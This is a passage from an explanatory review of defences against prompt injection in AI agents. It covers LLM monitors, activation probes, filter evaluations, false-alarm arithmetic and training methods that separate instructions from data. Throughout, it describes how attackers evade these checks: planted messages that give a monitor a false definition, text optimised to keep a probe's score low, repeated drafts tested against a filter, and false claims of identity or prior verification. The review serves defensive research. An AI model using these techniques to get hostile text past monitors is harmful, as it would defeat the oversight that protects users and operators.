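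Wang and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded and how many ordinary tasks the agent completed, rather than miss and false-alarm rates. On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher cut the attack success rate from 22% to 1% for the first attack and to zero for the second, while task completion fell from 73% to 71%. This means that roughly one in twenty of the first type of attack that would have worked still succeeded, and false alarms may have spoiled about one in 37 of the tasks the agent would have completed. Both estimates are loose because the test used only 200 sampled cases.

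The monitor achieves most of this without the excerpts or the extra training. On AgentDojo, it did about equally well when given the entire text instead of excerpts. The excerpts helped more with long code files, where they cut one attack's success rate from 10% to 3%. Without the extra training, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2% and 0% of the time. A small general model can apparently do well if its prompt contains the user's task, the proposed action and clear rules, which is encouraging for developers who can't train their own detector.

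The monitor still reads untrusted text, though, and an attacker can place a message for it beside the injection, where an excerpt will probably include it. Wang and colleagues tested this on the code files:

| Attack | Success without a detector | Success with AgentWatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary injections | 32–50% | 2–3% |
| Automated search against agent and monitor | 55–60% | 6–8% |
| Handwritten messages to the monitor | 21–28% | 3–9% |

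The most successful handwritten message gave the monitor a false, narrower definition of injection. AgentWatcher reduced its success rate from 22% without a detector to 9%, so about two fifths of the attacks that would have worked still did. The team adapted general search methods, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that resisting strong adaptive attacks remains very hard.

False alarms can be hard to avoid even with written rules. In one test, a user wanted a pencil set, and her inbox contained an email from a friend asking for a light bulb. The email included the friend's password and permission to pay from the friend's account. The benchmark labels this email harmless, but the monitor flagged it. A careful person who didn't know the friend might have flagged it too. Each check also takes about eight seconds, so Wang and colleagues recommend running AgentWatcher only before risky actions.

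### Detectors that read activations

Some detectors read the internal numbers, or activations, that the main model computes while it processes a text. The simplest is a linear probe. If h is the list of numbers at one position in the model, the probe computes

log-odds of an injection = w · h + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples. Running the probe takes very little extra compute because the main model has already computed h. Developers use probes as a first filter, like Claude Code's input probe, and send whatever the probe flags to a slower second check.

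The stranger can't instruct a probe, because a probe doesn't process words. But his email helps determine h, the activations the probe reads. To get past the probe, he needs text that makes the assistant obey while keeping the probe's score, w · h + b, low. Researchers have shown that attackers can optimise text to make a model's activations look harmless.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examines what else influences these detectors. In the usual test, a probe distinguishes the moments when an agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same conversations. Probes for six open models reached AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00. But a simple formula that used only position in the conversation and text lengths, with no activations, reached 0.91 to 0.98. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable moments and make the tool's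 output longer, so a probe can score well without recognising an injection.

Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with harmless versions of the same moment. They also trained new probes on data that included some of these harmless versions.

| Harmless text | Flagged by a standard probe | Flagged after the new training |
|---|---|---|
| The same conversation without the injection | 80% | 17% |
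| A harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% |
| An instruction to a person, such as a request to bring a laptop | 90% | 33% |

These figures are medians over the six models, in applications that the training data covered. The new probes' training data contained no instructions to people, which may explain why the probes still flagged a third of such instructions. The flagged text would include a good deal of Maria's ordinary office mail.

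In applications the probes weren't trained on, false alarms stayed low, but the new probes flagged only 58% of injections written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard ones. The agent had ignored most of the attacks the new probes missed there. With a threshold carried over from the training applications, the new probes flagged 82% of the attacks that succeeded against the agent, compared with 80% for the standard probes.

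The improvement also didn't require reading activations. Kale and Vishwanath used the same data to train a much simpler classifier, based on which words appear in the tool's output. It distinguished attacks from the same moments without an injection at least as well as the probe did. But its threshold transferred badly to new applications, where the classifier caught only 38% of the successful attacks.

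The methods also measure different things. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compared five ways of reading activations on two models. Methods trained to detect whether an injection was present tended to react more strongly to injections that failed, while some methods closer to how the model forms its response reacted more to those that succeeded. If Maria's provider wants to stop hijacks, a detector that ignores failed attempts is useful, but one that reports them could reveal an attacker who is still practising. The results also depended strongly on the prompt template, so a provider would need to retest the detector after changing the template.

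Probes need access to a model's internals, which users of closed models don't have. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a workaround in which a small open model processes the transcript of another model's work, and a probe reads the small model's activations. This method did about as well as using a separate probe for each model. But an attacker can also download the small model and test injections on it.

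### Why fixed tests flatter a detector

Developers often test detectors on collections of known injections. The training data may contain the same kinds of attack, and a shortcut that works on both sets will raise the test score. Kale and Vishwanath's probes show that this can happen even when the test examples are new. Known injections also have the weakness Schulhoff pointed out, because people usually wrote them to fool other models.

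An attacker who can test drafts against a detector can send only those that get through. Suppose the detector catches 99% of his drafts, and the drafts are independent. He will need 100 drafts on average to find one that passes, and has a 95% chance of finding one within 299. On a fixed test, the detector would have a miss rate of 1%, but the email he eventually sends gets through every time.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the developers had reported rates near zero. Four of the defences were filters that classify text before or after the main model. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these filters (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The study also included a public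 contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search for attacks succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them.

Each automated attack on a filter was a search that used the filter's verdict and confidence score as feedback. Someone who could neither see the verdicts nor practise on a copy of the filter would do worse, so a 90% success rate doesn't mean that nine out of ten single emails from a stranger would get through. But the contest participants succeeded with only limited feedback.

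Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business instructions, like the emails OpenAI has described, and a filter could catch them only by also flagging much more harmless text. Combining several filters didn't prevent the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful, within limits, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

### A hundred false alarms for each injection

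Even against an attacker who never adapts, a detector can be too expensive to use. Suppose Maria's provider checks a million messages, one in 10,000 of which contains an injection. The detector catches every injection and has a false-alarm rate of 1% (invented numbers):

| Messages | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With an injection | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

It flags about 100 harmless messages for each real injection, so only 1% of its alarms are correct. In general, if π is the share of messages with an injection, f the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate, the number of false alarms for each injection caught is

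f(1 − π) / (π(1 − m))

If the detector missed 10% of injections, there would be 111 false alarms for each injection caught, up from 100. Even with no misses, the provider would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% to get down to one false alarm per injection.

Kale and Vishwanath estimated costs for a much higher attack rate, one in 100 tool results. At the default threshold, a standard probe would send 315,000 of every million results to the second check, which would take about 88 hours of computing at one second per check. The improved probe would send 74,000, which would take about 21 hours. If only one in 10,000 results were an attack, and both probes caught every attack, the same false-alarm rates would mean that the standard probe flagged roughly 3,100 harmless results for each attack and the improved probe 650. A stricter threshold can hold false alarms at 1% of ordinary results,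 which brings the number back to 100 for each attack.

Published tests are often too small to show whether a detector meets such a target. DataSentinel flagged one of the 700 clean texts Liu and colleagues tested it on. Its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.7% at 95% confidence, which would mean up to 68 false alarms for each injection in Maria's case. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need to run the detector on about 30,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

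## Whether a model can be made to treat text only as data

Detectors would matter much less if a model could read an injection without obeying it. Maria's assistant would only report that a stranger wants the month's invoices. A monitor that read an instruction to answer "safe" would treat the instruction as one more fact about the email.

In September 2022, when prompt injection had only just been named, Willison wrote that he would trust only a clear, enforced separation between instructions and untrusted input. He sketched a request to a model with one parameter for each. OpenAI's editing interface already separated them in a similar way but didn't give that protection, and he suspected that vendors would have solved the problem by then if it were easy. That December, a commenter called Vladimir_Nesov wrote under Aligned AI's post about its prompt checker that the checker was doomed without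 syntax that distinguished authoritative instructions from possible attacks and that an attacker couldn't get round. He suggested several input and output channels with specialised roles, and thought fine-tuning (training a finished model further) might be enough to teach a model to use them.

### Where the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

Willison and Nesov both had SQL injection in mind, which parameterised queries reliably prevent. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous as a guide to design because it leads developers to expect a similar fix for prompt injection. A database distinguishes instructions, which the engine carries out, from data, which it stores or uses. In his view, marking the data, training models to prefer instructions and detecting injections all try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it.

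A monitor also differs from a database in that it has to work out what an email means. A database can store a customer's name without interpreting it, so it can keep the name away from the part that runs commands. A separate channel could stop the stranger from posing as the developer, but his words would still enter the computation that produces the verdict.

David C would rather treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. He repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing information from some party should have only that party's privileges. For a monitor, this rule suggests using verdicts only to add restrictions. If "unsafe" blocks an action and "safe" leaves every other safeguard in place, a stranger who obtains a false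 "safe" is no better off than if there were no monitor. But if "safe" replaces a request for Maria's approval, the stranger has in effect obtained her approval.

### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps the two apart. They treat a model g as a function of two arguments, instructions and data. Let s be a task, d the data for it, and x a probe, which is a short instruction that has nothing to do with the task. The separation score is

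sep(g) = E[D(g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d))]

Here g(s, x + d) is the distribution of the model's answers when the probe is in the data, and g(s + x, d) is the distribution when the probe is in the instructions. D measures how different the two distributions are, and E is the average over many combinations of s, d and x. A model that joined its two arguments into one text would score zero.

Nobody can compute this exactly, because a model has far too many possible answers. The researchers therefore gave each probe a witness, a word that is very likely to appear if the model carries out the probe and very unlikely otherwise. In one case, the task is to decide whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The witness is "murder". Testers can then estimate separation by counting:

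separation = (probes that produce the witness from the instructions but not from the data) / (probes that produce the witness from the instructions)

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 probes (invented numbers), and 800 produce the witness when placed in the instructions. Of those 800, 240 also produce it when placed in the data. The separation score is (800 − 240)/800, or 70%. The utility score is the share of all probes that worked in the instructions, here 80%, and is a rough measure of whether the model is still useful.

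Zverev and colleagues wrote 9,160 such tests and ran nine models on them, with the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. Separation ranged from 13% to 73%. GPT-4 scored 21% and the older GPT-3.5 scored 57%, perhaps because a more capable model can more easily do both tasks at once. Those models are now old, but researchers still use the tests. The probes are harmless questions not tailored to the model, so even a high score is only weak evidence that a model would resist a determined attacker.

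### Markers and roles

The simplest remedy is to put markers around the untrusted text and tell the model not to obey anything between them. An attacker can copy a fixed marker, as readers did with the 2022 checker, so Stuart Armstrong suggested generating a random sequence of fifteen characters for each check. Capital letters alone allow 26¹⁵ sequences, or about 1.7 × 10²¹, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the right one.

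Beth Barnes doubted that an attacker would need to guess the exact markers. She bet that anyone who knew roughly what they looked like could use a long prompt to make the models of the time ignore the real ones. Limiting the length of the prompt would make this harder. Other text can't change how ordinary software recognizes an exact marker, but a language model weighs the marker against the rest of the text. Armstrong thought the best eventual solution was to retrain the model so that it couldn't confuse the two kinds of text. Barnes agreed with the aim, but pointed out that OpenAI had presumably trained ChatGPT to tell the user's text from its own, and people could still get around that training.

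Markers and warnings help. When Zverev and colleagues chose the best of several prompts explaining which part was data, the average separation of seven open models rose from 38% to 53%, while utility fell by about five points. GPT-4's separation rose to 95%, although it may have had an advantage because the researchers used GPT-4 to write much of the test. It still carried out hundreds of probes it had been told to treat as data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls markers and labels useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. Developers may still find them worth using, but they don't provide the enforced separation Willison asked for.

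Chat models also have built-in labels called roles, mainly system (the developer's instructions), user and tool (whatever a tool returns). OpenAI's published rules rank them in that order and give tool results "no authority". But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the speaker more by how the text sounds than by its label. They put identical passages under different role labels and trained a classifier to recognise the label from the model's activations. They then tested the classifier on text that sounded like one role but had another's label. In four models, text that sounded like a user's message but had the tool label scored 76% to 88% as "user", according to Gros and Gleave. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion between roles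 to 70% where it measured the most.

### Mock tool calls

If tool results have no authority, a developer could present the text under review as a tool result. Gros and Gleave tested this idea on graders. They wrote a prompt with a mock tool call, in which the grader appears to have fetched a candidate's answer and received it as the tool's result. They compared this with a single user message and with a prompt split between system and user messages. They also tested the split prompt and the mock tool call with an added warning that the answer might be manipulative.

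Three other language models attacked each layout. In each search, the attacker had seven rounds to find a text that would sway the grader's verdict on any question. The researchers then tried the best text from each search on 60 new questions. The table gives the average success rates when the grader marked answers to school mathematics problems as correct or incorrect.

| Grader | One user message | System and user | Mock tool call | System and user, with warning | Mock tool call, with warning |
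|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |

Gros and Gleave compared a mock tool call with an ordinary layout 60 times, across seven graders and three tasks. The mock tool call was clearly worse in 29 comparisons and clearly better in only one, a result that could be due to chance. Moving the instructions to a system message didn't reliably help either, although results varied so much between searches that small differences in the table mean little.

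Gros and Gleave had expected the opposite. They suspect that models learn to believe tool results because these are usually correct in training, as when a program returns a calculation. Many of the successful attacks included a claim that someone had already verified the answer. Such a claim gives the grader false evidence as well as pressuring it, and it could be more convincing when a label makes it look like the output of a reliable tool.

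Other versions might do better. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before answering, the same attacks on the mock tool call succeeded 27% of the time instead of 97%. Graders that compared two answers were also much harder to fool, partly because the attacker didn't know which position the text would be in. The paper on SecAlign, a training method for resisting injections, had earlier reported that attacks on a similar layout with GPT-4o-mini succeeded 1% of the time, but it tested one simple attack and didn't search for stronger ones.

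These results support Willison's view, since a layout that followed the providers' own rules made several graders easier to fool. The warning cut the attack success rate on GPT-5.4 from 43% to 2%, which is a good reason for developers to try one, but it made little difference on Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Training a model to ignore the data

Developers can also train a model to respect the labels. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy, so that they follow the more trusted role when instructions conflict. The failures of mock tool calls suggest that this training doesn't always carry over to graders. The hierarchy is also not enough for a monitor, because it settles which of two conflicting instructions to follow, and a monitor should follow none of the instructions in the text it checks.

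StruQ (structured queries) puts the prompt and the data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the prompt. This is close to what Willison and Nesov wanted, but *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that it requires a different interface and a retrained model. A developer who rents access to a closed model usually can't provide either.

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, also put untrusted text in a message type of its own. They think earlier training methods gave feedback that was too coarse. Meta-SecAlign, for example, learns from pairs of complete answers, one that follows the user and one that follows the injection. Many real answers do both. SecOPD scores each token separately, as follows:

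1. The model in training reads an input with an injection and writes an answer.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same input without the injection and computes how probable each token of that answer would have been.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the copy gave it a higher probability than the model did, and less likely if the copy gave it a lower one.

With z_t for token t of the answer, its score is

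A_t = ln P_copy(z_t | clean input, earlier tokens) − ln P_model(z_t | injected input, earlier tokens)

Suppose the model answers the question about the product launch and then turns to the crows (the probabilities here are invented). The model gave the word that changes the subject a probability of 0.5, but the copy, which was not shown the probe, gave it 0.001. The word's score is ln(0.001/0.5), or about −6.2. The word "negative", which answers the real question, might get 0.5 from the model and 0.6 from the copy, for a score of about +0.2. The model therefore learns to drop the part about the crows and keep the answer about the product launch.

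The team trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from 2026, and attacked it with a second language model trained to break it. They used 1,024 examples from the tests by Zverev and colleagues and gave the attacker ten attempts at each. The attacks succeeded on 97.9% of examples without a defence, 94.0% with Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% with SecOPD. If the ten attempts were independent, 9.0% would mean a success rate of about 0.9% per attempt.

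Peng and colleagues report that usefulness stayed within a few percentage points of the original model's. When Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned seven older models in 2024, average separation reached 95.5% but average utility fell from 68% to 50%. The two teams measured usefulness differently, but this kind of training now seems to reduce it less than it did before.

Of these remedies, SecOPD best supports the view that imperfect defences are worth having, because it makes successful attacks much rarer with little downside. It doesn't give the guarantee that Willison wants. A simpler adaptive attack succeeded only 5.5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, but the trained attacker succeeded 94.0% of the time. A better attacker might also succeed far more often against SecOPD, particularly since the team has published the model and anyone can practise on it. SecOPD's advantage over Meta-SecAlign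 was small on AgentDojo's simulated agent tasks, where a fixed attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against SecOPD and 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign.

### Separate embeddings for data

All these methods leave the word "forward" with the same embedding whether Maria's provider or the stranger wrote it. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed this. The surrounding software labels each token as instruction or data according to where it came from, and the model rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees:

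(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

Nothing the stranger writes can change the label, so he can't prevent the rotation. The team then trained six small models on ordinary tasks, without showing them any attacks.

Separation rose by 12 to 44 percentage points compared with the same models trained with markers and a single set of embeddings. On Qwen3 8B, separation rose from 45% to 71% and utility from 59% to 66%. Four of the six models kept or improved their utility. On Mistral 7B, which had the largest gain in separation, utility fell from 45% to 25%. The team attributes this drop to the utility test, because Mistral did slightly better on another measure of usefulness. But Llama 3.1 8B's utility also fell, from 70% to 63%, and it did slightly worse on the other measure.

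In Llama 3.1 8B with rotated embeddings, a simple classifier could tell data tokens from instruction tokens perfectly from the first layer. The impossibility argument by Pant and colleagues depends on the two kinds of text sharing embeddings, so it doesn't apply at that level. Yet the model's separation score was 83%, meaning that it carried out about 17% of the probes it had followed as instructions even when they were presented as data. A model can therefore have complete information about which text is data and still sometimes carry out instructions in it. The rotation did help, since the model carried out almost twice as many probes when the researchers gave them ordinary instruction embeddings.

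The effect on fixed attacks was also partial. The average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injections hidden in emails, web pages and other text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another set. Another test resembles an attack on a monitor. The model must grant access only to someone who gives a secret code, and an attacker who doesn't know the code tries to get access anyway. The average success rate there fell only from about 45% to 37%. Zverev and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapted to the rotation.

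Separate embeddings build the distinction between instructions and data into the model more firmly than the other remedies do, but there is better evidence that SecOPD resists attackers. Someone could combine the two. For now, ASIDE also supports layering imperfect safeguards, and it weakens the hope that a separate channel would be enough by itself.

### What separation would do for a monitor

A monitor is a better candidate for separation than an assistant. Its template already has a slot for the text under review, so the software can always label the right tokens as data. It also never needs to obey that text, whereas Maria may want her assistant to do what a colleague's email asks. Gros and Gleave give the example of a user who tells a coding agent to complete the to-do list in a file, which requires the agent to follow instructions in a tool result. A monitor could lose most of its ability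 to follow instructions and still do its job. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of AI screening of job applications, cites fine-tuning as the strongest evidence that separate channels work, but fine-tuning again requires access to the model's training.

Suppose someone builds a monitor that never obeys the text it reads. As before, the stranger's original email has log-odds of +2 for "unsafe", and he can add one of two sentences. The first tells the monitor to pass the email. It raises the log-odds by 4 as a warning sign, and would lower them by 5 if the monitor obeyed it. The second falsely claims that he is Maria's accountant, which lowers the log-odds by 3. All the numbers are invented.

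| Added sentence | Ordinary monitor | Monitor with perfect separation |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | +2 |
| Command to pass the email | +1 | +6 |
| False claim to be the accountant | −1 | −1 |

If the model separates instructions from data perfectly, the command only makes the email look more suspicious. The false claim works just as well as before, and at a threshold of 0.5 it gets the email through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly argues that agents can put false data into a tool call without following any outside instruction.

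Accidental influence would also remain, even if a model separated instructions from data perfectly. Such a model wouldn't obey a hidden line in a paper that told it what score to give, and a guard model wouldn't write the article that a prompt asks for. But the Wikipedia passages that changed guard models' verdicts were not instructions, and neither was the blank space that graders passed as a correct answer. The separation score wouldn't reveal these weaknesses, because it counts only whether a model carries out the probes. A developer would also have to measure flip rates, using both false claims and irrelevant text.

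A monitor can't disregard every claim in an email, because honest senders make claims too. To decide whether to believe the stranger, it needs evidence from outside his email, such as the accountant's address in Maria's contacts. This supports the designers who would have a monitor judge the proposed action without reading the email. Their approach doesn't help with a CV, though, because the monitor still has to decide how much of the text to believe.
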